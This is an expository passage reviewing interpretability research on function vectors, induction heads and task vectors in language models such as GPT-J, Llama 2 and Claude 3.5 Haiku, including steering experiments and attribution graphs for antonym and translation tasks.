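The vector taken from the heads also did better than the average of the whole state. Adding that average at the same layer of GPT-J gave 79.5% accuracy on shuffled-label prompts and only 9.5% on zero-shot prompts. Some of the difference may come from the choice of layer, since the whole state had worked better for antonyms at layer 12. Hendel and colleagues reported higher accuracy for their task vectors, but they replaced the state instead of adding to it, and used different tasks and models.

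On 34 further tasks, function vectors gave zero-shot accuracies of 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 (70B). In GPT-J, they had little effect on a few tasks, including classifying sentiment, naming an athlete's sport and giving synonyms. Because the synonym vector has little effect in GPT-J, researchers can't compare it with the antonym vector in that model to test whether the antonym vector pushes the model towards adjectives in general.

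### Using the vector in ordinary sentences

A vector that worked only in prompts laid out like the original ones might represent a step in filling out a template, so Todd and colleagues first tested it in 20 other layouts, such as one with "input:" and "output:" in place of "Q:" and "A:". Adding the vector raised average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, with large differences between layouts.

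The researchers then tested the vector in ordinary sentences, such as "When I think of x, I usually", with a query word in place of x. They added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within the next five tokens, or ten for capital cities. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy for each task across five sentences, or three for capitals.

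| Task | GPT-J alone | GPT-J with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0–3% | 46–68% |
| Capitalisation | 4–13% | 76–98% |
| Plurals | 0–0.3% | 36–83% |
| Past tense | 0–1% | 16–67% |
| English to French | 0–0.3% | 19–51% |
| Country to capital | 4–23% | 57–72% |

One of the sentences began "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". With the antonym vector added, GPT-J completed it with an antonym of x 52.7% of the time, for example giving "correct" for "erroneous". The vector outweighed the meaning of the sentence, much as inserted task vectors outweighed conflicting demonstrations.

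The demonstrations for the English-to-French vector paired single words, but the vector sometimes led GPT-J to write more than one French word. When GPT-J had to complete a sentence about synonyms for "link", it gave "lien" and then continued in French, repeating the prompt's wording in translation. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captured more than the demonstrated task. It might instead have captured something less specific, such as a tendency to write in French. The researchers kept adding the vector as the model wrote, and a French word makes more French likely even without the vector, so these continuations can't show that the vector represents sentence translation.

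### Combining tasks by addition

Some tasks have two parts. To give the capital of the last country in a list, a model must select an item and then convert it. If a function vector is the sum of a part for selecting and a part for converting, researchers should be able to build the vector for this task from three others:

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

Here Last-Copy repeats the last item, First-Capital gives the capital of the first country, and First-Copy repeats the first item. Writing each vector as a sum of its two parts gives

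(last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy) = last + capital

For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the combined vector should produce "Paris". Todd and colleagues compared such combinations with ten demonstrations of the full task and with a vector extracted from those demonstrations. This time they counted all queries. The results for GPT-J varied widely:

| Task on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
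|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capitals, the combined vector nearly doubled the accuracy GPT-J reached with demonstrations. GPT-J could evidently retrieve many of the capitals it had failed to give, so it may have failed because it didn't infer the two-part task. The vector probably did more than make names of capitals more likely in general, since any of the five countries could supply one. But the last country is also the nearest to the answer, which might make its capital easier to retrieve.

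For French, the combined vector almost always failed, and it did little better in Llama 2 with 13 or 70 billion parameters. Its success with capitals varied between models. It scored 37% in the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 86% when the model was given demonstrations, but 94% in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 81% with demonstrations. So the sum works quite well for some tasks in some models, but not in general.

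*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) describes a simpler combination of vectors, which researchers optimised for each task instead of extracting from heads. Adding the antonym vector to the English-to-French vector produced a vector for giving the French antonym of an English word. This combined vector performed competitively, though not as well as one optimised directly on ten examples of the combined task.

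### How these heads differ from induction heads

Function-vector heads can look like induction heads because, in a prompt with demonstrations, both attend mainly to the demonstrated answers, such as "cold" and "small". But an induction head makes those words more likely, while the output of a function-vector head helps the model produce an answer that may not appear in the prompt.

Repeated sequences of random tokens separate the two kinds of head more clearly. Todd and colleagues found that only three of their ten heads in GPT-J behaved strongly like induction heads on these sequences, giving 31–56% of their attention to the token that followed the current one in the earlier copy.

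#### The earlier case for induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had proposed induction heads as the main source of in-context learning. In the models it studied, these heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the models' ability to use their context improved sharply at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing a head from a finished model can't show that the improvement happened because such heads formed. Better evidence came from an architectural change that made induction heads easier to form. With this change, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier.

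That ability differs somewhat from doing a task from demonstrations. The 2022 paper measured it by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. A damaged model can score higher on this measure. For example, if damage raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.3 at token 50 and from 2.6 to 2.8 at token 500, the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.5, although the model predicts worse at both positions. Removing most heads other than induction heads did raise the score. The paper's explanation is that the context can help with more tokens once the model's ordinary predictions get worse.

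#### Removing each kind of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both behaviours and listed the top 2% for each. Seven models had no head on both lists, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still related, since in most models the typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than about 90–95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

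Yin and Steinhardt then removed heads by replacing their outputs with an average over all the tasks, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and removing either kind lowered it more than removing random heads. Since some heads score well on both measures, they repeated the test, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the opposite.

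With these exclusions, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. This difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model removing either kind had about the same effect. Earlier studies may therefore have attributed to induction an effect that came from heads that also carry task information.

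In the comparison of the 50th and 500th tokens, by contrast, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The earlier paper and this one therefore reached different conclusions largely because they measured different abilities.

The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. The researchers selected them for their effect on answers to prompts with demonstrations, and selected induction heads for where they attend in random text. The selection method for function-vector heads was therefore closer to the final test. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by using separate tasks for selection and testing, but both sets contained the same general kind of task.

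Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in three models of the 3-billion-parameter class. One was an ordinary transformer, one had grown during training by duplicating layers, and one looped through the same block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed answers after demonstrations more than removing induction heads did. But the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one did, so the balance also depends on how developers build the network.

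#### The order in which they form

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. Many of them had earlier behaved like induction heads, then lost that behaviour as they began to carry task information. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

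There are two proposed explanations for why some function-vector heads start as induction heads. Induction may be a simpler early mechanism that helps the network learn the function-vector mechanism. This would explain why induction appears first, but not why some function-vector heads never showed much induction. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another function, so that their induction scores fall as the other function develops. In that case, heads without induction should matter less, but removing them considerably harms performance. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

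Accuracy on tasks with demonstrations began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads formed. Induction heads may therefore have contributed to the early gains, even if larger models barely depend on them for these tasks later.

### Heads that copy meanings or pass on arithmetic rules

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that don't fit neatly into either group. They were looking for heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens, which they call concept induction heads. Llama 2, for example, splits "waxwing", the name of a bird, into "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head's output just before the word makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head probably carries information about more than the next token.

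The tests used lists of ten words followed by the same words in another form, such as their translations or antonyms. Removing concept heads from Llama 2 7B lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not on plain copying. Without ordinary induction heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. With 32 of those heads removed, it paraphrased a passage of prose it was supposed to copy.

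Copying can contribute to tasks such as antonyms even though the answer is a new word. To give "slow" as the antonym of "fast", a model needs both the meaning of "fast" and the rule to apply to it. Concept heads seem to supply the meaning, and function-vector heads the rule. So if antonym accuracy falls after a head is removed, that doesn't show whether the model has lost the meaning or the rule.

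Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found attention heads that attend like induction heads but pass on a rule. They gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". With 16 such demonstrations, Gemma-2 (9B) gave the shifted answer, here 7, in 86% of cases. At the final equals sign, six important heads attended to the earlier answers. When the researchers replaced those heads' outputs with the ones the same heads produced on ordinary sums, the model returned to normal addition every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

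Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to simple prompts in which the model would otherwise repeat a number x, and found that each head contributed a different part of the "add one" task. One head made x + 1 more likely, another made x less likely, and a third made all digits above x more likely. Together, nine heads raised the answer by one. This helps explain why a function vector needs several heads, and why testing them one at a time shows only small effects.

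In Llama 2 7B, these heads were entirely different from the ones Todd and colleagues had identified. They were in layers 29 to 31, near the end of the network, while the function-vector heads were all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that the late heads are a special case of function-vector heads, which a model uses when the rule applies to the result of an earlier step. A fixed list of heads may therefore leave out some that a model uses for a two-step task.

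### What each demonstration contributes

A function vector is usually an average over many prompts, but a model has to infer the task from a single prompt. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a function vector for each prompt by summing the selected heads' outputs on that prompt, then asked how much each demonstration contributes to the vector. Their main results are for Gemma-2 (2B), but they also tested five other models of up to 27 billion parameters.

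To isolate one demonstration, they blocked attention so that the last token could attend only to that demonstration and the query. The selected heads then gave a smaller vector v_i for demonstration i. The researchers tested whether the full vector is approximately a weighted sum of these:

v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n

This doesn't follow simply from the fact that an attention head always outputs a weighted sum of what it copies from each position. The weights normally depend on the whole prompt, and removing the other demonstrations could change them completely. Wang and colleagues made the test harder by using a single set of weights for many prompts, so the second demonstration in each prompt, for example, had the same weight, w_2.

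The sum closely matched the real vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 on every task (1 means two vectors point the same way). Adding the reconstructed vector to zero-shot prompts recovered most of the accuracy that the real one gave. In a smaller test with 20 demonstrations, adding it gave 82–112% of the real vector's accuracy.

As a control, the researchers compared each full vector with the v_i from other prompts for the same task. The similarity was still often 0.80–0.85. Much of what a demonstration contributes is therefore common to the task rather than specific to its words, as one would expect of a task representation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the vectors' dimensions, the similarity fell to almost zero.

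#### Clear and ambiguous demonstrations

Some demonstrations leave the task ambiguous. "Let → let" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", but "make → made" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues mixed ambiguous and clear demonstrations and compared ordinary runs with runs in which the demonstrations could not attend to one another. The table gives the weights for five demonstrations. In the ambiguous past-tense prompts, only the second and fourth demonstrations were clear.

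| Task and condition | w_1 | w_2 | w_3 | w_4 | w_5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, isolated demonstrations | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals, ordinary run | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous past tense, isolated demonstrations | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous past tense, ordinary run | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When the demonstrations were isolated, later ones generally contributed more. In ordinary runs, the clear demonstrations contributed the most in ambiguous prompts, and the last demonstration, which was ambiguous, contributed almost nothing. The heads' attention changed in the same way. With ten past-tense demonstrations, three of them clear, the clear ones received 32% of the attention to demonstrations when isolated and 61% in ordinary runs.

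Earlier demonstrations might produce this improvement by changing where an attention head attends, through its queries and keys, or what it copies, through its values. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one, and attends most where the two match. It then copies a value vector from each position in proportion to its attention.

To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues combined queries and keys from one kind of run with values from the other. Let F(a, b) be the accuracy that the resulting function vector gives on zero-shot prompts, where a stands for the queries and keys, b for the values, 1 for an ordinary run and 0 for an isolated one. The contribution of the queries and keys is their average effect under both kinds of value:

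½ [F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½ [F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)]

On ambiguous prompts, this contribution was at least 0.05 in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt layout, while the matching contribution of the values reached that level in only 56. So information from other demonstrations improved the vector mainly by changing where the heads attended. On ordinary tasks, neither contribution reached 0.05 in 48 of 90 combinations, probably because every demonstration already showed the rule clearly.

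This partly resembles the Bayesian account, in which ambiguous demonstrations also have little effect. But in the Bayesian account, evidence accumulates. A head's attention weights add up to one, so it averages what it copies, and more demonstrations need not produce a stronger vector. Wang and colleagues suggest that this averaging could also help explain why a few wrong labels do little harm.

The results also bear on whether a model simply finds the demonstration most like the query and adapts its answer. The researchers replaced either the query or the demonstrations when computing the last token's query vector, leaving the rest of the run unchanged. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the query mainly reduced total attention to the demonstrations, while replacing the demonstrations shifted attention from the clear ones to the ambiguous ones. The heads therefore attended more to demonstrations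 that revealed the task, whether or not they resembled the query. Capitalisation was an exception, with the query having more influence on which demonstrations received the most attention. On tasks without ambiguity, the pattern varied, and for capital cities the query often mattered more.

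## Whether a task vector triggers a computation or only favours certain words

When researchers add a function vector for antonyms to GPT-J, the model answers with antonyms, but this doesn't establish that the vector represents the task. A simpler explanation is that the vector only makes certain words more likely, and the model's ordinary associations determine which of them it produces. Another is that the vector shifts a word's representation by a fixed offset, so that the same offset takes "France" to "Paris" and "China" to "Beijing".

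The two versions are almost equivalent if the vector acts directly on the output. The model computes the logit of each token k as u_k · h, where h is the final hidden state and u_k is a vector it has learned for that token. Adding v to the state gives

u_k · (h + v) = u_k · h + u_k · v

The last term doesn't depend on the query, so v adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. (This ignores a normalisation step that rescales the state before the output.) Suppose the query "China" gives logits of 9 for "China", 6 for "Beijing" and 2 for "Warsaw", and the vector adds 5 to every capital. "Beijing" now has the highest logit, 11, although the vector contains no information about which capital belongs to which country. If the vector instead triggers a computation, its effect on a word should depend on the query.

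### Offsets between related words

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) make the best case for the deflationary account in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They studied nine tasks in models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, concentrating on capital cities, capitalising words and the past tense. After each layer, they converted the hidden state at the last token directly into words, a method called the logit lens. When the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium was prompted for the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19. The MLP in layer 19 caused the change by adding a vector to the residual stream.

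To test whether this vector worked for other countries, the researchers gave the model a repeating string such as "table mug free China", which made "China" the likely next word without mentioning capitals. They then replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Poland prompt. The right capital became the top word in 21.3% of cases, and its typical rank improved from about tenth to third. Similar vectors put the right word first in 53.5% of cases for capitalising words and 7.8% for forming the past tense. Subtracting the capitalising vector made words lower-case, as expected of an offset.

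The mechanism seems to be limited to facts and word forms that the model has to recall. When the answer already appeared in the prompt, the stage at which "Poland" was the top word disappeared. Removing 24 MLPs from BLOOM, the largest model, lowered accuracy on a colour-naming task by 17% when the model only had to copy the colour, and by 73% when it also had to capitalise the word. Merullo and colleagues also found no sign of the mechanism in relations that are not one-to-one. In GPT-J, the vector for capitalising words worked well, but those for capital cities and the past tense were less effective.

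Models therefore do use something like word offsets for some tasks. Todd and colleagues give three reasons to think that function vectors work differently.

### Tasks that run in both directions

"Hot" is the opposite of "cold", and "cold" is the opposite of "hot". Suppose a fixed offset v turned the vector for each word, w and w′, into the vector for the other:

w + v = w′
w′ + v = w

Substituting the first equation into the second gives w + 2v = w, so v = 0 and w = w′, which means the two words would need identical vectors. So no fixed offset can map antonyms in both directions, yet a single function vector gives antonyms for many words.

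This rules out a fixed shift, but not every simple map. The map w′ = c − w, with a fixed vector c, also reverses itself when applied twice, because c − (c − w) = w. Adding a vector to the residual stream can't turn w into −w, so a later part of the network would have to do that, though the step could be very simple.

A fixed boost to adjectives also survives the argument if the model already associates each word with its opposite. Let s(a → b) be the logit of b when the query is a, and let β_b be the boost that the vector adds to b. To get both answers right, the model needs at least

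s(hot → cold) + β_cold > s(hot → hot) + β_hot
s(cold → hot) + β_hot > s(cold → cold) + β_cold

When we add these together, the boosts cancel:

s(hot → cold) + s(cold → hot) > s(hot → hot) + s(cold → cold)

If the model tends to repeat the query word, giving certain words the same boost for every query can't make it answer each adjective in a pair with its antonym. But if the model already prefers the opposite to a repetition, the vector may only need to make both adjectives more likely than words such as "food".

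Tasks with longer cycles are harder to explain in this way. Todd and colleagues made one vector for "next item" and another for "previous item", using days, months, letters and numbers. Both raised GPT-J's accuracy, and the examples they give include cases where the sequence wraps around:

| Query | GPT-J alone | With the "next" vector | With the "previous" vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
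| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Sunday |
| December | December | January | November |
| z | z | a | y |
| seven | eight | eight | six |

Suppose each vector only adds fixed amounts to the logits, whatever the query. With the "previous" vector, the previous day must then get a higher logit than the following day for all seven queries. Adding up these seven conditions cancels the fixed amounts, because each day is the previous day for one query and the following day for another. The model's original logits must therefore have a higher total for the previous days than for the following days. By the same reasoning, the "next" vector requires the opposite, which is a contradiction. So if both vectors work for all seven days, at least one of them must change how the model uses the query. Todd and colleagues report average accuracy and a few examples, but not the result for every day.

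### Rebuilding a vector from the words it favours

Todd and colleagues also converted each function vector directly into a distribution over tokens. The vector for capitals gave cities such as Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, and the past-tense vector gave verbs such as "received" and "changed". The antonym vector gave words that suggest reversal, including "negate", "destroy" and "counterpart", while the French vector gave nonsense.

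If favouring these words were all that a vector did, another vector that favoured them equally should work just as well. The researchers used optimisation to build such vectors, matching either the top 100 tokens or all 50,000 or so in the vocabulary. They then added them to zero-shot prompts:

| Task | Original vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
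| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For antonyms, a vector that matched only the original's top 100 tokens lost nearly all of the effect, so favouring those tokens can't explain why the original works. Capitals give the strongest support to the view that a task vector only favours certain words, because the matching vector kept about 70% of the original accuracy. Favouring city names may therefore account for much of what the capitals vector does.

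Matching all the tokens recovered most of the accuracy for antonyms and nearly all of it for French. This does not show that the favoured words are sufficient, because so close a match may nearly recover the original vector. In GPT-J, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and each logit is a weighted sum of those numbers after normalisation. The probabilities of 50,000 tokens are more than enough to determine the vector's direction, including any parts that matter for reasons other than the words they favour, whereas 100 tokens leave most of the vector undetermined. Some loss of accuracy is still unsurprising, because the match was not exact and normalisation removes information about the vector's length. It is less clear why matching all the tokens worked worse for capitals than matching 100, though the results for capitals varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 and 18.5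 percentage points.

Reading words from the vector is also problematic because the conversion uses the model's final output step, but the researchers add the vector about a third of the way through the network, where the same direction may have a different effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that vectors can work well without decoding into sensible words. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, using the difference between the average hidden states with and without demonstrations. Some vectors that gave over 90% accuracy decoded into fragments such as "aber" and "oman". On average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers for the task.

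Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation instead of answers. But every prompt template in the experiment contained a word that indicated the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vectors may have helped mainly with the format. In Mistral, adding a vector often made the right answer readable in later hidden states, but in Llama and Gemma it sometimes changed the final answer without making the right answer readable in those states.

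A more informative test is to measure which words a vector makes more likely for a particular query. When Todd and colleagues added the capitals vector for the query "South Africa", the log-probability of the first token of "Pretoria" rose by 4.7. London, Moscow and Paris, which are among the cities the vector itself decodes into, rose by only 1.0 to 1.3. For "Syria", "Damascus" gained 4.9, while those three cities gained about 2. The antonym vector likewise made "flexible" and "dynamic" more likely for the query "static", but hardly changed the probability of "counterpart" or "destroy".

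If the vector had directly boosted the words in it, those words should have risen most for every query. The later layers must instead have combined the vector with the country or adjective. However, they may have computed something looser than the intended task. For "South Africa", the vector also strongly raised the first tokens of Johannesburg, Durban and Kimberley, as if the task were to name a city in that country.

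### Why function vectors fail in late layers

Function vectors work best in early and middle layers, and their effect falls to almost nothing about two-thirds of the way through the network. In Llama 2 (70B), which has 80 layers, the effect drops sharply after layer 48. If a vector acted directly on the output, adding it late should work just as well, because the residual stream should carry it to the output from any layer. Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors depend on nonlinear computations in the middle layers. Merullo and colleagues' offsets, by contrast, did work in the last quarter of GPT-2 Medium.

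The two kinds of vector could belong to different stages of the same process. Attention heads might pass on the task, and a later MLP might then write the offset from "Poland" to "Warsaw". In that case, the function vector would trigger a computation, but a simple one.

Todd and colleagues added the same vector at every layer without rescaling it, so the late drop could also occur because the vector becomes too small relative to the residual stream to matter. The residual stream usually grows in length as layers add to it, and normalisation then divides by that length. If the stream is ten times as long in a late layer, a vector of the same size changes the normalised state by about a tenth as much.

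Nadaf's experiment largely controls for size, because it used a separate vector for each layer and tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 times the original. Early layers still tended to work best. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the best layer was on average layer 11 for antonyms and 6.5 for capitals. So size probably isn't the whole explanation, although these prompts already indicated the task.

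Normalisation can also weaken a vector added at particular layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes vectors that researchers trained to improve reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors added at layers 23 and 24 worked less well than those at neighbouring layers. When the researchers moved the layer-24 vector past the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, most of the drop in performance disappeared. So a drop at one layer doesn't always mean that the model has passed a necessary computation. But this problem affected only two layers, so it doesn't explain a decline through the last third of a network.

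Even if later layers are necessary, they might only convert the vector into a boost for a class of words. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) examined how many layers the vector must persist through to have its effect. They added a function vector at its usual layer, then subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned it into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have mostly remained after the subtraction. In two models and four word tasks, early subtraction removed the task-specific effect. The effect remained only when they subtracted the vector late, at depths where unrelated vectors of the same size also began to affect the answer. The later layers therefore seem to need the vector itself to remain present through much of the network.

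### Comparing the vector with the model's own states

Shih and colleagues also tested whether a function vector recreates the state that the model reaches when it does the task from correct demonstrations. They started from shuffled-label prompts and changed the state at the final token. As a reference, they copied in the states from a correct prompt at a chosen layer and every layer after it, which produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table shows how much each change favoured the right answer over an alternative, as a fraction of the reference:

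| Change at the chosen layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Other vectors as large as the full-strength one | 0.18 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.09 |

The natural change is the difference between the model's states on the correct and shuffled prompts. At full strength, the function vector was 77 times as large as this difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. The researchers had multiplied the vectors by 15 and 10, whereas Todd and colleagues used theirs unscaled. At the chosen layers, 7 and 8, the final token may also not yet have received much information about the task. The results therefore show that these vectors don't work by reproducing the model's state at those layers, but the models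 may still have a natural task state.

The results with comparison vectors are a bigger problem for the task account. In Llama, only the vector for the right task had much effect. But in Qwen, a function vector for a different task restored the past tense at least as well as the past-tense vector did, while a random vector had a smaller effect. The function vectors in Qwen therefore seem to help the model answer properly in general, more than they specifically make it change the tense.

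In another test, Shih and colleagues kept the task the same but changed which labels stood for its answers. Without intervention, the models followed the new labels, but the vector's effect did not switch with them, and part of it stayed with the original label. Part of the vector's effect is therefore to favour particular words.

For comparison, the researchers used a task where they knew what changing the model's internal state should do. They trained a Qwen model to track a position through a series of moves and write down each intermediate state. They then altered the internal representation of one state without changing the written token. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after similar changes in random directions. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly. Word tasks rarely allow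 such a strict test, because no one knows the exact steps a model should take to turn "hot" into "cold".

### Mappings that one vector cannot carry

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that a task vector acts as one blended demonstration, which would explain why one failed to swap the case of letters. The researchers saw signs of this blending in a pretrained model, where the final arrow in the prompt attended broadly to the demonstrated answers just before the layer where task vectors worked best.

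They also tested Llama-7B on other two-way tasks, where the model had to infer the direction from the query. The fourth column gives half the average of the vector's one-way scores, the expected score if the model can make either conversion but picks the direction at random.

| Two-way task | Ten demonstrations | Task vector | Half the one-way average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French | 54% | 35% | 39% |
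| English and Spanish | 64% | 43% | 41% |
| "go" and "going" | 80% | 41% | 48% |
| "go" and "went" | 52% | 33% | 47% |
| "dog" and "dogs" | 76% | 51% | 42% |

The vector scored near chance on most tasks, except antonyms and copying letters, where it scored 98%. The researchers attribute both exceptions to the two mappings that a single demonstration can represent, reversal and copying. On the other tasks, the model scored higher with demonstrations, though some remained difficult.

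That explanation is incomplete. In the simplified model, all outputs are multiples of one another, so one vector could not give different capitals for different countries or copy 26 different letters. Pretrained models do both with one vector, so their later layers must supply information that the blended demonstration lacks.

The view that a task vector only favours certain words also predicts the failures at translation, since a vector from mixed prompts would favour both English and French words. It predicts the success with antonyms too, because the answers in both directions are adjectives. The antonym task, Todd and colleagues' best-known counterexample to word offsets, is therefore one of the few two-way tasks that could be done by favouring a class of words. The results for next and previous days are harder to reconcile with this view.

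The failures are also consistent with the task account. "Translate into French" is a single instruction, but "translate into whichever language the word is not in" also requires the model to check the query. One vector might carry the simple instruction and lose the condition. Inserting a separate vector at every arrow of a prompt with four demonstrations helped Llama-13B only slightly on the two-way tasks. It scored 72.5%, compared with 70.4% for a single vector and 67.2% for the demonstrations alone.

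### Moving an operation from numbers to letters

A function vector is usually the same for every query, but a model might represent an operation differently for each input. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested whether an operation's effect on one input carries over to a different input in another set of symbols. The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three sets of symbols, which were the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit binary strings. The operations were to give the next item, the previous item or the mirror image in the sequence.

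In one case, Shan took the model's hidden state on a prompt for the number before 3 and subtracted its hidden state on a prompt for the number after 3. Shan then added this difference to the model's hidden state on a prompt for the letter after "i". The unpatched answer is "j", but if the difference carries the change of operation, the model should shift towards "h". The source answers, 2 and 4, don't favour either letter.

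Shan chose 36 combinations of prompt wording, symbols and operations, and set the criteria for success, before testing them in two separate rounds. Five combinations passed the first round and three passed the second, but only the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters passed both. Many of the others failed because the model couldn't do the tasks reliably enough without intervention.

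In the successful case, the patch moved the model 55% of the way from its usual preference under "next" to its usual preference under "previous". Random vectors of the same size had little effect. A difference vector from the wrong change of operation moved it 29% of the way, so only about half of the effect was specific to the right change. A second run with different software gave the same results, which makes a programming error less likely but adds no evidence about other models.

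A constant boost to certain letters can't explain this average shift. Over the full cycle, every letter is the previous answer for one query and the next answer for another, so the boosts would cancel. But Shan did not test whether the average difference over all the numbers works as well as the separate difference for each number. If it did, a fixed direction for the operation would be enough, with later layers applying it to the letter. A much worse result would mean that the part that varied with the input mattered too.

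## Tracing the steps that carry out a task

When a vector makes a model give antonyms, we know that later layers can use the vector, but not how they get from "fast" to "slow". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They prompted it in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small", and it answered each prompt with a word for "large" in the same language.

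### Separate features for operation, operand and language

A neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, so instead of tracing individual neurons, the researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. This network has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at once. To label a feature, the researchers read texts in which it is active. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

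The graph describes the transcoder, which might work differently from the model it imitates. Lindsey and colleagues therefore grouped and labelled the features first, then changed the activity of whole groups in the original model and observed its answers. In the antonym prompts, they could replace three parts of the computation separately:

| Part replaced | Where it was active | Replacement | The model's answer |
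|---|---|---|---|
| Operation ("antonym") | Middle layers, last token | Synonym features | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| Operand (the size meaning of "small") | Early layers, on the word "small" | Heat features from the word "hot" | An opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Output language | First few layers, last token | Features for another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

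The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but worked in all three languages. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. But the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English words than on the French or Chinese ones.

The operand swap left the antonym features unchanged, but the answer changed from a word for "large" to a word for "cold", so these features can't work by promoting "large" in particular. They might promote adjectives in general, with "cold" chosen because of its ordinary association with "hot". The operation swap makes that less likely, because synonyms of "small" are adjectives too. Todd and colleagues could not make this comparison in GPT-J because the synonym vector had little effect there.

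In the operation swap, the synonym features came from a prompt about the same word, "small", so they might have carried a particular answer, such as "little", in a form that several languages share, rather than the operation of finding a synonym. This is less likely for the antonym features, which according to their labels are active before opposites of various adjectives. Taking the synonym features from a prompt about a different word would have made the test stricter.

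For the swap to work, the researchers also had to set the synonym features to six times their activity in the synonym prompt, though the answer began to change at about four times. The phrase asking for an opposite was still in the prompt, and features outside the replaced group may have continued to represent it.

### The step missing from the graph

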